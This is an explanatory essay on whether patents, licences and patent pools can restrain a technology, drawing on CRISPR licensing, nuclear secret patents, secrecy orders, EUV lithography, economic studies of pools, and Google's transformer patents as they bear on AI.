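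The bioethicist Nienke de Graeff and colleagues object that private patent owners lack a fair procedure and a public mandate. Broad consulted outside experts and published its reasons, which is more than most licensors do. But it chose the experts itself, and the farmers, patients and smokers affected by its terms had no right to a hearing or an appeal. It also had little experience of farming. According to the headline of *LSPN Europe 2017* (2017), a report from a conference on life-science patents, Broad had "no clue" about licensing CRISPR in agriculture.

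Sherkow, who helped promote ethical licences in 2017, later became more cautious. Scheinerman and Sherkow (2021), in *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents*, point out that private licences control many of the most controversial uses of gene editing, outside the reach of democratic institutions. They warn that the restrictions "could rapidly reverse themselves". Broad could license gene drives next year without anyone's permission, and so could a company that bought the patents.

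Stanford faced a similar objection in the 1970s. Its scientists were leading the debate on safety while the university was applying for a patent. Reimers recalled a colleague's concern that Stanford might seem to be strengthening its own position while others held back their research. Stanford offered to let the government take over the patent, and the government considered abandoning the application but decided to leave it with the university.

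Broad's defenders can reasonably reply that an owner has to choose either way, since licensing CRISPR for every purpose would also have been a decision about gene drives made without a public mandate. Guerrini and colleagues proposed that licences should complement public regulation, not replace it. Scheinerman and Sherkow accept that private owners can respond to public pressure, as Monsanto did over sterile seeds.

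Governments' existing powers over patents would also have been poorly suited to blocking particular uses of gene technology, because these powers mostly widen access. Scheinerman and Sherkow list several, such as the power to make the owner of a publicly funded invention license it to others.

The objection therefore seems stronger when a restriction is permanent or serves the patent owner's interests. It would be a serious problem for a pool of AI companies whose safety terms also excluded their competitors. *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy* cites research on public attitudes which found that people accept a role for companies in turning research into treatments but do not want them involved in governance. A nonprofit like Broad is less open to suspicion, although it also earns money from its licences.

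### What the restrictions achieved

The most famous misuse of CRISPR so far happened despite Broad's terms, which had forbidden Editas to do this kind of work. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling the CCR5 gene, which another Chinese team had already edited in embryos that could not develop.

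But Editas's promise bound only Editas. Broad's US patents had no effect in Shenzhen, and according to *Can gene editing reduce postharvest waste and loss of fruit*, the University of California's side held the CRISPR rights in China. Even someone who owned a Chinese patent and found a court willing to enforce it would have had to know about the experiment before the pregnancy to prevent it, and He Jiankui had kept it secret. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison, a far stronger deterrent than an infringement suit.

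Broad's restrictions on its own licensees are harder to assess. Guerrini and colleagues stress that courts can enforce them, but give no example of a court doing so. They were writing only a few months after the Monsanto deal, and licensees had little reason to break the terms. Monsanto had promised seventeen years earlier not to sell sterile seeds, and Editas wanted to treat patients, not edit embryos. Even if licensees kept to the terms, that would be little evidence of how well such restrictions work when breaking them is profitable.

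Such restrictions could still have some value, because a company's plans can change and a written ban makes it harder for a new manager or owner to change them. But outsiders often cannot tell what the contracts contain. Broad intended to put the same restrictions into later agricultural licences, according to Corporate Knights, a business magazine. Yet when Monsanto announced a licence for Cpf1, another of Broad's editing tools, it did not disclose the other terms. This is why Guerrini and colleagues wanted licensors to publish their restrictions, even if they kept the prices secret.

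A years-long dispute with the University of California's side over the basic CRISPR patents has also weakened Broad's position. *Early “reduction to practice” of the CRISPR–Cas9 invention in eukaryotic cells* explains that Broad lost at the European Patent Office because other scientists had published the technique before its European filing in December 2013, while its opponents obtained patents in more than 30 countries. Broad won at the US patent office in 2022, but in May 2025 the Federal Circuit set aside part of that decision and sent the case back. The University of California's side gave up two of its main European patents in 2024.

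Trade partly makes up for this. A grower who wants to sell edited fruit in the United States, Canada, China and Australia may need permission from both sides, and would then have to obey both sets of terms. Restrictions in one large market can therefore shape a product that companies want to sell worldwide. But they do not stop someone who needs to use the technology only once, in a country of their choice, as He Jiankui did.

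Engineers have also developed other editing tools. Two older ones, zinc finger nucleases and TALENs, were close to producing commercial products in 2016, and Cpf1 has patents separate from those on the original CRISPR system. Developing a new tool to avoid paying for a licence takes years of basic research, according to *In vivo Genome Editing Therapeutic Approaches for Neurological Disorders*, so Broad's patents gave it leverage for a while. But that leverage shrinks as alternatives appear. In 2024, the biotechnology company Profluent released OpenCRISPR-1, an editing protein it designed with the help of AI, free for research and commercial use under a licence that asks users to act ethically.

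## How have governments used patents to control nuclear and chipmaking technology?

Stanford and the Broad Institute could restrict gene technology only through their licences, but a government that owns patents can also classify research, cut off funding and ban exports. US officials used patents alongside these other powers to control nuclear and chipmaking technology, and the patents were usually less important.

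### Szilard's patents on the chain reaction

In 1934 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled Germany for England, applied for several British patents on nuclear processes. One described a chain reaction, in which neutrons (uncharged particles in the atomic nucleus) would trigger reactions that released more neutrons. Szilard wanted the armed forces to take over this patent and keep it secret, which British law allowed. The War Office refused in October 1935, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in February 1936.

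Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, argues on his blog, Restricted Data, that Szilard's patent described neither a bomb nor really a reactor, although people sometimes call it a patent on the atomic bomb. Nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium, which makes both possible. Szilard's main examples used carbon and beryllium, and depended on heavy forms of the neutron that he had little reason to think existed. The Admiralty kept the patent unpublished until 1949, but it contained almost nothing that a weapons programme could have used.

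In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian explains that a secret military patent was a way to make officials read Szilard's idea, and that Szilard hoped they would fund research on it. He did not expect a British patent to stop German scientists. The officials did not fund the research, and in 1938, after disappointing experiments with indium, Szilard gave up on the chain reaction and suggested that the Admiralty withdraw the patent, as he recalls in *The Intellectual Migration*.

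Szilard also had a more ambitious idea, which resembles the proposals for an ethical pool of AI patents. In letters to the Cambridge physicists John Cockcroft and Ernest Rutherford, Szilard (1936) said that he did not regard the patents as his property and that physicists should not profit from them. He thought an industrial revolution might follow if a heavy form of the neutron existed, and that scientists could use patents to "exercise some measure of influence over a socially dangerous development". He suggested that Cockcroft, James Chadwick, Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot might decide who should administer the patents. If no disinterested body could be found, he would rather withdraw them.

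Szilard had trouble giving the patents away. He considered assigning them to Cambridge's Cavendish Laboratory, decided this was not feasible, and offered them to a government department. The department accepted one but refused another, which covered making radioactive elements with neutrons, and the patent office then published the refused patent under his name.

The choice of trustees would also have been a problem, because Joliot, one of the four people Szilard had trusted to control the field for everyone's benefit, became a competing patent owner. After the discovery of fission, Szilard asked physicists not to publish research on chain reactions. He persuaded colleagues in the United States, Britain and Denmark, but Joliot published his results in 1939, and in May of that year his team began filing its own patents on nuclear reactors. Wellerstein considers the campaign against publication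 more important than the patents, because it led physicists to start reviewing papers for security risks, and this system developed into wartime secrecy.

### The Manhattan Project's secret patents

The French applications worried Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime research. A granted patent would have publicly revealed that a reactor might work, and disputing the applications would have meant discussing atomic energy in public. According to Restricted Data's *This Week in Nuclear History*, Bush wrote to the patent commissioner in March 1942, and the commissioner found a solution in a law from the First World War. He could declare an application secret, and nobody would then examine it until the secrecy ended.

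Bush then set out to put all nuclear inventions in the government's hands. Captain Robert Lavender led the patent staff of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. According to Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, they recorded more than 5,600 inventions between 1942 and January 1947, and filed some 2,100 secret patent applications. The inventions fell into 493 subject classes, from the processing of raw ore to the bomb itself. Wellerstein told the public radio station WVIA (2008) that it was "an attempt to get a patent monopoly on an entire brand new industry".

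Picker (2014), a law professor, follows Wellerstein in thinking that the government wanted the patents so that it could control the atomic field after the war. He points out that American patent law would not have stopped an enemy from building a bomb. Lavender gave a narrower reason when a Senate committee questioned him. He expected outside scientists to rush to file patent applications as soon as the first bomb went off, and wanted the government to have filed first.

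The programme also stopped the project's own scientists from gaining influence through patents. Szilard tried to use his rights in the first reactors to win a say in how the project was run. General Leslie Groves, its head, told him to sign them over or leave, and Szilard signed. Groves didn't need a stronger patent to win because, as the employer, he controlled access to the work.

The government struggled to secure patents on work done without a contract. Glenn Seaborg's team at Berkeley had done most of its basic work on plutonium before coming under a government contract, so the inventors, their university and Bush all wanted the patents. The dispute took about ten years to settle, and in 1955 each inventor received $100,000.

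The French patents remained a problem until 1959, when a US court rejected them because they did not explain well enough how to make and use a reactor. Wellerstein finds this a little unfair, since the judges were assessing a 1939 description after engineers had built working reactors. But he points out that a French victory would have changed little, because the government could have declared the patents to be in the public interest and used the invention anyway. The French physicists would have earned royalties but had no control over American reactors.

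Secrecy kept the bomb designs from the public during and after the war, and the government decided who could work on them through its funding and control of the laboratories. The patents mostly protected the government from other people's patents. Wellerstein's longer article, *Patenting the bomb* (2008), describes patents in its abstract as, in hindsight, an inadequate and perhaps unnecessary way to control such weapons, but stresses that the bomb was then new and essentially unregulated. Bush and his colleagues used patent law partly because there was no nuclear law yet. People have suggested using patent law for AI for the same reason.

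### Congress removes weapons from the patent system

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress barred patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) or for using it in a weapon. The Act also revoked existing patents of this kind and required the government to compensate their owners. For an invention with other uses, such as a vacuum pump, the owner kept the patent but could not enforce it against anyone authorised to use the pump for making fissionable material.

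Newman and Miller, in *Patents and Atomic Energy*, explain why the patent system didn't fit. A patent on a new way of producing plutonium would have published the method. Keeping such patents secret forever would have made lawsuits over them nearly impossible. (Newman had been counsel to the Senate committee that worked on the Act, so he was hardly a neutral observer.)

They also argued that inventors lost almost nothing. Under the Act, nobody could manufacture equipment for making fissionable material without a licence from the new Atomic Energy Commission, and only the government could use atomic weapons. An inventor with a valid patent on a bomb component would still have needed official permission to make it, so losing the patent had "little more than semantic significance".

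The Act removed patent owners' rights over the use of their inventions in nuclear research, partly so that scientists could build their own apparatus without permission. Congress wanted atomic energy to develop and feared that patent owners would suppress inventions or build monopolies. Esvelt's plan for gene drives would not have worked under such a rule.

In 1954 Congress replaced the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 with a law that gave private companies a larger role. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Inventions relating to atomic weapons, and filing of reports*, still bars patents on inventions useful solely in an atomic weapon. Wellerstein found that lawyers worked around this by describing bomb parts in general terms. One patent covers a switch for closing many electrical circuits at almost the same instant. The plutonium bomb needed such a switch to set off its 32 explosive charges.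 The patent office granted the patent in 1976, more than thirty years after the application.

### Secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made permanent the US government's wartime power to keep patent applications secret. The government can now impose a secrecy order on any US patent application, including one from an inventor who has never worked for it.

The U.S. patent office screens new applications against a list of sensitive subjects and sends any that match to a defence or other security agency. If the head of that agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office must impose a secrecy order (Federal Register, 2025). In 1980 a committee of the U.S. Congress complained that the office "waits table for invention secrecy".

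While a US secrecy order is in force, the patent cannot be granted, and neither the inventor nor anyone else who knows of the invention may disclose it without permission. An inventor who does so risks a fine, prison and the loss of the patent. In peacetime the government must renew the order every year, but it can do so indefinitely. The government applied for a patent on a uranium-enrichment process in September 1945, and the patent was granted only in 2004. Its term began in 2004 because, under the law in force when the government applied, a patent's term ran from the date it was granted.

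According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, the mildest secrecy orders on patent applications restrict exports but still allow disclosure for legitimate business purposes, while the strictest classify the application.

Inventors can ask the agency to lift a secrecy order, and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce if it refuses. But Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, notes that they may not know why the government chose their application, which makes the choice hard to challenge. The list of sensitive subjects is secret, but a 1971 version that the Federation of American Scientists obtained included solar generators and inflatable boats.

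Inventors can also claim compensation, though the 1980 report called this right "more illusory than real". In one of the few cases with a public result, two inventors sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled for $63,000. Nestor thinks the orders may violate the First Amendment because they forbid speech in advance, but it is very hard to get a court to hear that argument.

At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which publishes figures from the patent office. The government had imposed 356 of them in the preceding year, almost three times as many as in the year before that. Speakers in a video, *Your patent sucks*, give a figure of 6,543 for the 2025 fiscal year. The video is a less reliable source, but its figure is consistent with the earlier ones.

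Most of the secrecy orders cover inventions that the government made or paid for, so they mainly restrict what its own staff and contractors can disclose. Private inventors received only 76 of the 674 new orders between 2020 and 2024, and none in 2024.

These figures don't show whether any secrecy order covers an AI method. The published counts sort orders by agency and severity, not by technology, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that the criteria are secret too. An order on a targeting system that uses machine learning would not be surprising, because the Navy and Air Force requested most of the new orders in 2024. An order on a general training method would be a much bigger step. In 2012 the patent office asked the public whether it should also hide inventions that matter to the country's economic security. That change might have covered commercial AI, but the legal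 test is still harm to national security.

Secrecy orders would be a weak tool against AI companies because they affect only people who apply for patents. They don't reach a laboratory that keeps its method to itself. A laboratory that publishes a paper first leaves little for an order to hide, and US law lets inventors file for a patent up to a year after publishing. Nestor argues that a 2013 reform that widened this exception has made the orders less effective. An order also doesn't stop a competitor that discovers the same method independently and uses it without filing.

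The best evidence on the effects of secrecy orders comes from the Second World War, when the patent office imposed more than 11,000 of them and lifted most when it ended. Gross, an economist, found that the orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. They also made the inventions harder to commercialise, and other inventors built on those inventions less. The affected firms shifted their patenting to other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960.

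Secrecy orders can therefore slow a technology by withholding the patent and hiding the information, whereas a patent owner controls a method by publishing it and suing those who use it. The firms' reaction also suggests that AI laboratories would file fewer applications if they expected secrecy orders, and the government would then learn less about their work.

### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

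Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and light of a shorter wavelength lets them print smaller features. The most advanced AI chips depend on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and focus it with mirrors.

Much of the early research on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took place at three US Department of Energy laboratories: Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley and Sandia. When government funding ran out in the mid-1990s, Intel organised a consortium, EUV LLC, to pay for the work. Intel, Motorola and AMD founded it in 1997. The consortium spent roughly $250 million and in return received rights to license the laboratories' inventions for use in lithography.

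The consortium's members made chips, so they needed another company to turn the research into machines. The strongest candidates were Nikon and Canon of Japan, then the leaders in lithography. But because the inventions came from public laboratories, the US government had a say in who could license them, and there was strong opposition in Washington to helping Japanese competitors with research that taxpayers had started. Neither company became a licensee, but the American firm Silicon Valley Group did. In 1999 the government also let in ASML, a Dutch company smaller than its Japanese rivals.

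In return, ASML reportedly agreed to set up research and manufacturing in the United States and to buy about 55 percent of the components for its machines from American suppliers. It seems to have kept these promises only in part. In 2001 it bought Silicon Valley Group, which had a factory in Connecticut, and in 2013 it bought Cymer, a Californian company that makes the light sources. Both sites now produce important parts of EUV machines, but ASML assembles the finished machines in the Netherlands. It is hard to tell from public information whether ASML ever reached the promised share of American components. It also had good commercial reasons for both acquisitions, so it's unclear how much the licence influenced them.

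The licence gave the US government leverage only while ASML needed the laboratories' research. That leverage was bound to fade because patents expire. A patent filed in 1998 would have expired in 2018, before chipmakers began mass production with EUV around 2019.

The exclusion of Nikon and Canon is also weaker evidence for the power of patents than it seems. Both companies worked on EUV without joining the consortium, and Nikon built test machines before abandoning the technology. ASML succeeded after two decades of expensive engineering, with mirrors from Zeiss and money from its largest customers. Access to the American research probably helped, but the patents covered only a small part of the knowledge needed to build a working machine.

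Export law now keeps EUV machines out of China. ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to ship one, and in 2019, after American lobbying, the government let a licence for a Chinese chipmaker lapse. In 2023 the government extended its controls to some older types of lithography machine. The United States also has rules that can cover a machine made abroad if it contains enough American parts or if its maker used certain American technology or software. These rules do not depend on who owns the patents. US export regulations exempt information that appears in a published patent.

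A patent owner could not have achieved the same result, because ASML had permission to use the laboratories' inventions and US patents do not cover sales from the Netherlands to China. Export law also requires the seller to seek permission before shipping, whereas a patent owner can usually act only afterwards.

The 1999 bargain may still have helped the later controls indirectly. American rules are easier to apply to ASML because its machines contain so many American components, which the US government had asked for as a condition of access to the research. The government's aim was to create jobs and business for American suppliers, not to keep the machines away from Chinese AI developers.

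## Do patents and patent pools slow a technology down?

The US government used its nuclear and lithography patents alongside secrecy, funding and export bans, so it is hard to tell what the patents achieved by themselves. Economists have tried to isolate the effect of patents in other industries, and have found that patents can slow later invention, but mostly in certain fields and between certain kinds of firm. They have much less evidence that patents reduce the use of an existing technology.

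Most of these studies count patents, because the records are complete and go back a long way. But a fall in patenting doesn't always mean less invention. Firms may keep their methods secret, or stop filing patents they only wanted for self-defence. Invention can also slow while use grows quickly, if an industry makes millions of copies of a machine that hardly improves. For people who want to limit the deployment of AI, only a fall in use helps directly. Slower invention would make future systems less capable, but it wouldn't stop anyone from using today's.

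### The sewing-machine pool

In the early 1850s the leading American makers of sewing machines were suing one another over patents. They settled in 1856 by forming the Sewing Machine Combination, the first patent pool in the United States, which lasted until 1877. *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* (Lampe and Moser, 2010) compared innovation before, during and after the pool. Patenting fell while the pool existed, especially among its members. The machines' speed in stitches per minute, which doesn't depend on anyone's decision to file a patent, also improved more slowly during the pool.

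The pool made it cheaper to license the nine patents needed for a state-of-the-art machine. But members paid less than outsiders and were less likely to be sued, so new firms turned to inferior kinds of machine that the pool's patents did not cover.

This study covers only one pool, and the Civil War took place while the pool was operating. Even if the pool slowed invention, it didn't keep people from using sewing machines. Singer, one of its members, sold roughly a hundred times as many machines in 1876 as in 1856.

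### Twenty pools from the 1930s

During the Depression the US government relaxed its competition laws and let many industries form pools. Lampe and Moser's *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation* (2013) studied pools in 20 industries, from hydraulic pumps to Phillips screws, using 75,396 patent applications filed between 1921 and 1948.

The patent office sorts inventions into narrow classes. Lampe and Moser compared 433 classes that contained a pooled patent with 828 related classes that did not. Before the pools formed, patenting followed similar trends in both groups. Afterwards, each additional pooled patent in a class was associated with about 14 percent fewer applications per year. The decline was 11 percent when they gave more weight to frequently cited patents, so it was not limited to trivial patents. With another statistical method, the 14 percent estimate fell to about 9 percent.

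Almost all of the decline came from the 38 classes in which the pool combined patents from competing firms. Applications fell from 4.2 to 2.6 a year in those classes and barely changed in the 327 classes with only one pooled patent. Lampe and Moser conclude that pools discourage innovation by weakening competition. Some pools divided up markets between their members, and others sued newcomers. Two makers of furniture slip covers filed their first suit nine days after pooling their patents.

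Thirty-eight classes is a small sample, and patenting in them was unusually high before the pools formed, so it might have fallen somewhat anyway. These pools could also do things that competition law would normally forbid, so they are better evidence about cartels that own patents than about a pool that licenses everyone on equal terms.

### Colour film

The study's best evidence that a pool delayed the use of a technology comes from the film industry. In the early 1930s Technicolor dominated high-quality colour film with a process that ran three strips of film through a special camera. The process added about 30 percent to the cost of an average film. Technicolor and Kodak were each working on a cheaper method that needed only one strip and an ordinary camera.

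The two firms pooled their patents in 1934, and work on the cheaper method slowed. Until 1945 their agreement also barred Kodak from commercially processing the wide single-strip film that studios would have used. The government sued in 1947, and court settlements in 1948 and 1950 required both firms to license their patents to others. Kodak spent $15 million on colour film between 1921 and 1948, more than $3 million of it in 1948 alone. In 1950 it launched a single-strip film good enough for studios. Lampe and Moser checked 1,912 American films and found that the share in colour rose from 20 percent in 1950 to 58 percent in 1954.

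Studios also had a new reason to film in colour, because they were losing audiences to television, which was still almost entirely black and white. But the episode resembles a restraint pool more closely than the sewing-machine case does, because the delay depended on two companies controlling the best methods and on one agreeing by contract to hold back. The firms did this to protect Technicolor's profits, and the government eventually stopped them.

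### The Wright brothers and the aircraft pool

Popular histories often give early aviation as an example of patents holding back an industry. The Wright brothers' 1906 patent covered a way of balancing an aeroplane by twisting its wings. They claimed that it also covered any other device that moved the two wing edges in opposite directions. Their rival Glenn Curtiss used hinged flaps instead. The Wrights sued him in 1909 and won in 1914. According to *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988), Curtiss's lawyer then had him make a small change to how the flaps worked, which forced the Wright company to start a new case.

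By early 1917 the successor to the Wrights' company was demanding $1,000 per aeroplane, and some manufacturers hesitated to take military contracts for fear of being sued. After the United States entered the First World War, Congress passed legislation that would have let the government take over the patents. The manufacturers formed a pool in July. Members paid $200 per aeroplane, most of it to the Wright and Curtiss companies, and could use each other's patents. They could also use new patents at no extra charge, unless arbitrators found that an invention was a major advance. The Justice Department later challenged the pool for reducing competition in innovation, as it had the carmakers' smog-control pool, and the pool ended in 1975.

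Katznelson and Howells (2015) dispute the traditional account, in which the patents crippled American aviation and the pool rescued it. In *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, they argue that officials invented the crisis to get patents cheaply. They say the Wrights licensed their patent widely and never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing, even after winning their case against him. According to *Patent Wars Sidebar*, a page on a website about the brothers, Katznelson and Howells found that production, patents and investment were all rising before 1917. *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (2014), a summary of their work published by Oxford University Press, suggests that the pool itself may have depressed innovation, since patenting fell and sales hardly grew in the following decade.

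Katznelson and Howells' first argument is stronger than their second. Growth before 1917 suggests that the patents didn't paralyse the industry, although war in Europe was increasing demand, and the industry might have grown faster without the patents. The slump after the pool could easily have come from the collapse in military orders when the war ended in 1918, and Katznelson and Howells themselves call the effect on innovation a hypothesis. Their argument was also part of a political fight over patent reform. Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015) disputes one of their main claims and complains that opponents of reform would use their article.

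Neither account offers much support for using patents to restrain AI. The Wright company wanted royalties and did not try to keep aeroplanes on the ground. Once the government needed aircraft, the patents stopped being an obstacle within a few months.

### Patents that judges struck down

Comparing patented inventions with unpatented ones is misleading, because people are more likely both to patent a promising invention and to build on it. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) avoids this problem by using US patent appeals, where a computer assigns three judges to each case at random. Judges differed widely in how often they voted against the patent, from 24 to 76 percent of their cases. Whether a patent survives therefore depends partly on luck that is unrelated to how promising the invention is.

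The study used 1,357 court rulings on patent validity from 1983 to 2008 and measured later work by counting the new patents that cited the disputed patent. Inventors must cite a relevant patent even after a court has struck it down. Invalidating a patent increased citations to it by about 50 percent over the next five years, which implies that a patent that survived reduced later work by about a third. The increase began only two years after the ruling, which suggests that new inventors were entering the field rather than just reacting to the publicity.

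Most patents had no detectable effect. The average increase in citations came from computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments, with none in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. It came entirely from patents owned by large firms, and most of the additional citations were from small firms. Galasso and Schankerman think that licensing negotiations are most likely to fail in these cases. An owner may ask too much because it doesn't know what the invention is worth to a small firm, and a firm that needs licences from many owners may not be able to afford them all.

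The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 3 percent to about 120 percent. Patents that reach an appeal court are also much more valuable than most, and the study measures the effect of removing a patent, not of never granting one. A citation shows that someone patented a related idea, but not that anyone used it.

### Genes and German chemicals

Galasso and Schankerman cite two earlier studies which found that intellectual property reduced later biomedical research by 20 to 40 percent. One, by the economist Heidi Williams, looked at genes sequenced by the company Celera, which relied on contract terms to control its data. In 2019, Williams and Bhaven Sampat published a study of patents on human genes, which found that the patents had little or no effect on average on the number of scientific papers, clinical trials and diagnostic tests. They compared genes in successful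 patent applications with genes in rejected ones, and also used differences in leniency between patent examiners, much as Galasso and Schankerman used differences between judges.

Some cases differ from the average. Myriad Genetics used its patents on two genes linked to breast cancer to stop other American laboratories from selling tests for them. Competitors began offering tests almost immediately after the Supreme Court struck down some of the main claims in June 2013. The patents had given Myriad a monopoly but had not halted testing, because Myriad sold the test itself.

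Under a First World War law of 1917, the US government seized German-owned patents and later licensed many of them to American firms. To test how this affected invention, Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena used nearly 130,000 patents to compare chemical fields in which firms took such licences with similar fields in which they did not. American inventors patented about 20 percent more in the licensed fields, though much of the increase came years later. The comparison accounts for anything that affected all American chemistry equally, but tariffs and the loss of German imports may have helped the licensed fields more than others.

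This study suggests that the German patents had been holding American inventors back. The delay also suggests that being able to read the patents and having permission to use them were not enough, because firms still had to learn how to make the chemicals. A company that knows how to train large models already has much of the practical knowledge it needs to use a new training method, so ending a restriction on one would probably have a faster effect.

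### The Medicines Patent Pool

The Medicines Patent Pool shows that a pool can speed up the supply of a product while limiting where it is sold. Unitaid, an international health agency, set up the pool in 2010 to make HIV drugs cheaper in poorer countries, and the pool later added treatments for other diseases. Drug companies license their patents to the pool, which licenses them to manufacturers of generic drugs. Each licence lists the countries where those manufacturers may sell.

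Pfizer's 2021 licence for its Covid-19 pill Paxlovid covered 95 countries with about 53 percent of the world's population. It left out several middle-income countries, including Brazil and China. Manufacturers in China could make the pill for export under the licence, but could not sell it in China.

Galasso and Schankerman have also studied this pool, using data on drugs for HIV, hepatitis C and tuberculosis. Generic manufacturers took out many more licences for a patent once it entered the pool, but launches and sales of the drugs rose much less. They attribute the gap to the pool's bundling of countries, since each licence covers the whole list even if the manufacturer plans to sell in only a few of them. Counting only licences would therefore exaggerate how many more patients got the drugs.

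Lucy Xiaolu Wang, another economist, compared drug purchases before and after drugs joined the pool and found that the share of generics rose substantially. She also found that clinical trials increased, so wider use did not reduce research in this case. The comparison is imperfect because companies choose which drugs to offer and which countries to include, although both studies tried to correct for this.

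An AI pool could copy this structure and license a method for some countries or uses only. But customs officers and national regulators do a lot to enforce the drug pool's limits, because officers can inspect shipments of pills and manufacturers usually need a regulator's approval before selling them. By contrast, anyone can send a copy of a trained model across a border in minutes. The drug pool's terms also serve its patent owners' commercial interests, since the owners want to supply the listed countries and protect their profits elsewhere.

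### Does the evidence apply to software?

In the fields where Galasso and Schankerman found an effect, as in AI, products combine many inventions and many different firms own the patents. Iain Cockburn and Megan MacGarvie found that, across 27 types of software product between 1990 and 2004, a 10 percent increase in the number of patents relevant to a market reduced the rate at which new firms entered it by 3 to 8 percent. However, firms with relevant patents of their own were more likely to enter.

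Both studies suggest that patents mainly hold back small firms. The companies with the most advanced AI models are large, have patents to trade and can afford to fight in court. Ordinary patent enforcement might therefore reduce the number of AI start-ups without slowing these companies much.

Evidence on pools in computing is mixed. Lampe and Moser cite one study in which innovation in optical disc drives fell after a pool formed, about as much as it had in sewing machines. They also cite a study of open-source software, in which slightly more firms entered the fields where IBM had contributed patents. IBM made those patents available for free, so that result is weak evidence about pools that impose conditions.

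Restrictions on an AI method might also work too slowly, because developers could replace the method before the restrictions had much effect. Patenting in the 1930s fell by about 9 percent on average in the first five years after a pool formed, and by 17 percent after that. Even the effect of striking down a single patent took two years to appear.

These studies may underestimate how much patents could slow a technology, because nearly all the owners wanted to make money and most would have licensed at the right price. An activist who refused every offer would block more than they did. But refusing would also give AI companies a stronger reason to find a substitute or challenge the patent in court, and none of these studies can show which effect would be larger.

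No one could yet repeat Galasso and Schankerman's comparison for AI either, because it relied on 25 years of appeal rulings and AI patents have so far led to few lawsuits.

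## Which core AI methods are patented, and would the patents hold up?

Technicolor and Kodak could delay cheap colour film because they controlled the best methods. Google's patents on the transformer are the closest equivalent in AI.

### Google's transformer patents

Eight Google researchers introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The transformer relies on self-attention, which lets a network weigh every part of a text against every other part. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the network computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the other tokens' keys to decide how much each one matters, then mixes their values in those proportions. In the original design, an encoder read the input, such as an English sentence, and a decoder wrote the output, such as a German translation, one token at a time.

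Google filed its first application in May 2017, about three weeks before the paper appeared. The US patent office granted the first patent, number 10,452,978, in October 2019. Its broadest claim has three main elements:

1. An encoder network that receives the input and produces an encoded representation of each part of it.
2. In each layer of the encoder, a self-attention step that uses queries, keys and values.
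3. A decoder network that receives the encoded representations and generates the output.

A product infringes only if it contains all three. Models like GPT use self-attention, but they have no separate encoder, because the same layers process the prompt and the answer. The law firm Cravath notes in *How ChatGPT Understands Context* (2024) that this is why people often call GPT "decoder-only". A contributor to a forum discussion, *Is the current legal situation with patents different?*, concludes that the patent does not cover GPT-2. Arapacke Law's *What Founders Must Know Before the Most Valuable AI Patents* says that using attention does not automatically infringe the patent. Google could argue that the lower layers of a GPT-style model act as an encoder, but a court would probably find this unconvincing.

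The first patent could still matter for other systems. OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper has an encoder and a decoder. Many models that accept images use a separate transformer to encode the picture and then pass the result to a language model, an arrangement that looks quite similar to the one the patent claims.

Google's later patents are a bigger problem for GPT-style models. A patent owner can file a "continuation", a new application with different claims based on the same original description. *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez et al., 2020) is Google's first continuation, granted in July 2020. Its independent claims, which don't refer to any other claim, do not mention an encoder and require only a decoder that receives a representation of the input and generates the output step by step, with self-attention over the positions it has already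 generated.

That is close to how GPT works, but the claim requires each layer, at every step, to receive an input for every earlier output position and compute an updated representation for each. Most companies instead store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, so the model processes only the newest token at each step. A company could argue that it therefore does not do what the claim describes. Google could reply that the stored numbers come from the same calculation, and US courts sometimes find infringement when the difference from the claim is insubstantial.

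Google seems to have written its later claims more broadly. In *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks*, Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues (2022) sought a claim that mentions neither an encoder nor an input sequence, and requires only that the network receive "one or more" earlier outputs at each step. Google filed this application in September 2021, more than a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Patent owners can legally write new claims to cover what competitors have built, provided that the original description supports them, and this is common. Patent Leaderboard's *Illia Polosukhin*, a list of one inventor's patents, shows another grant in the family in February 2025. The Canadian Intellectual Property Office has a version that requires only a self-attention network and a second network of "one or more neural network layers" to process its output. The top layer of almost any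 transformer might count as that second network.

Google also has a family of patents for models without an encoder. *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that joins the prompt to the tokens written so far, runs the whole sequence through masked self-attention layers (which cannot look ahead), and picks the next token from the resulting scores. This closely matches how a typical chatbot works. Patent offices often grant narrower claims than an application seeks, but Google has obtained at least three US patents in this family, granted in January 2023 and January 2024 (Trea, *Ryan Sepassi*) and in July 2025 (Patent Leaderboard, *Etienne Pot*).

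The original family should expire in May 2038. The decoder-only family should expire in October 2038 or somewhat later, because the patent office sometimes extends a term to make up for its own delays. Google does not appear to have sued anyone over either family, and it has given away some rights through its open-source releases.

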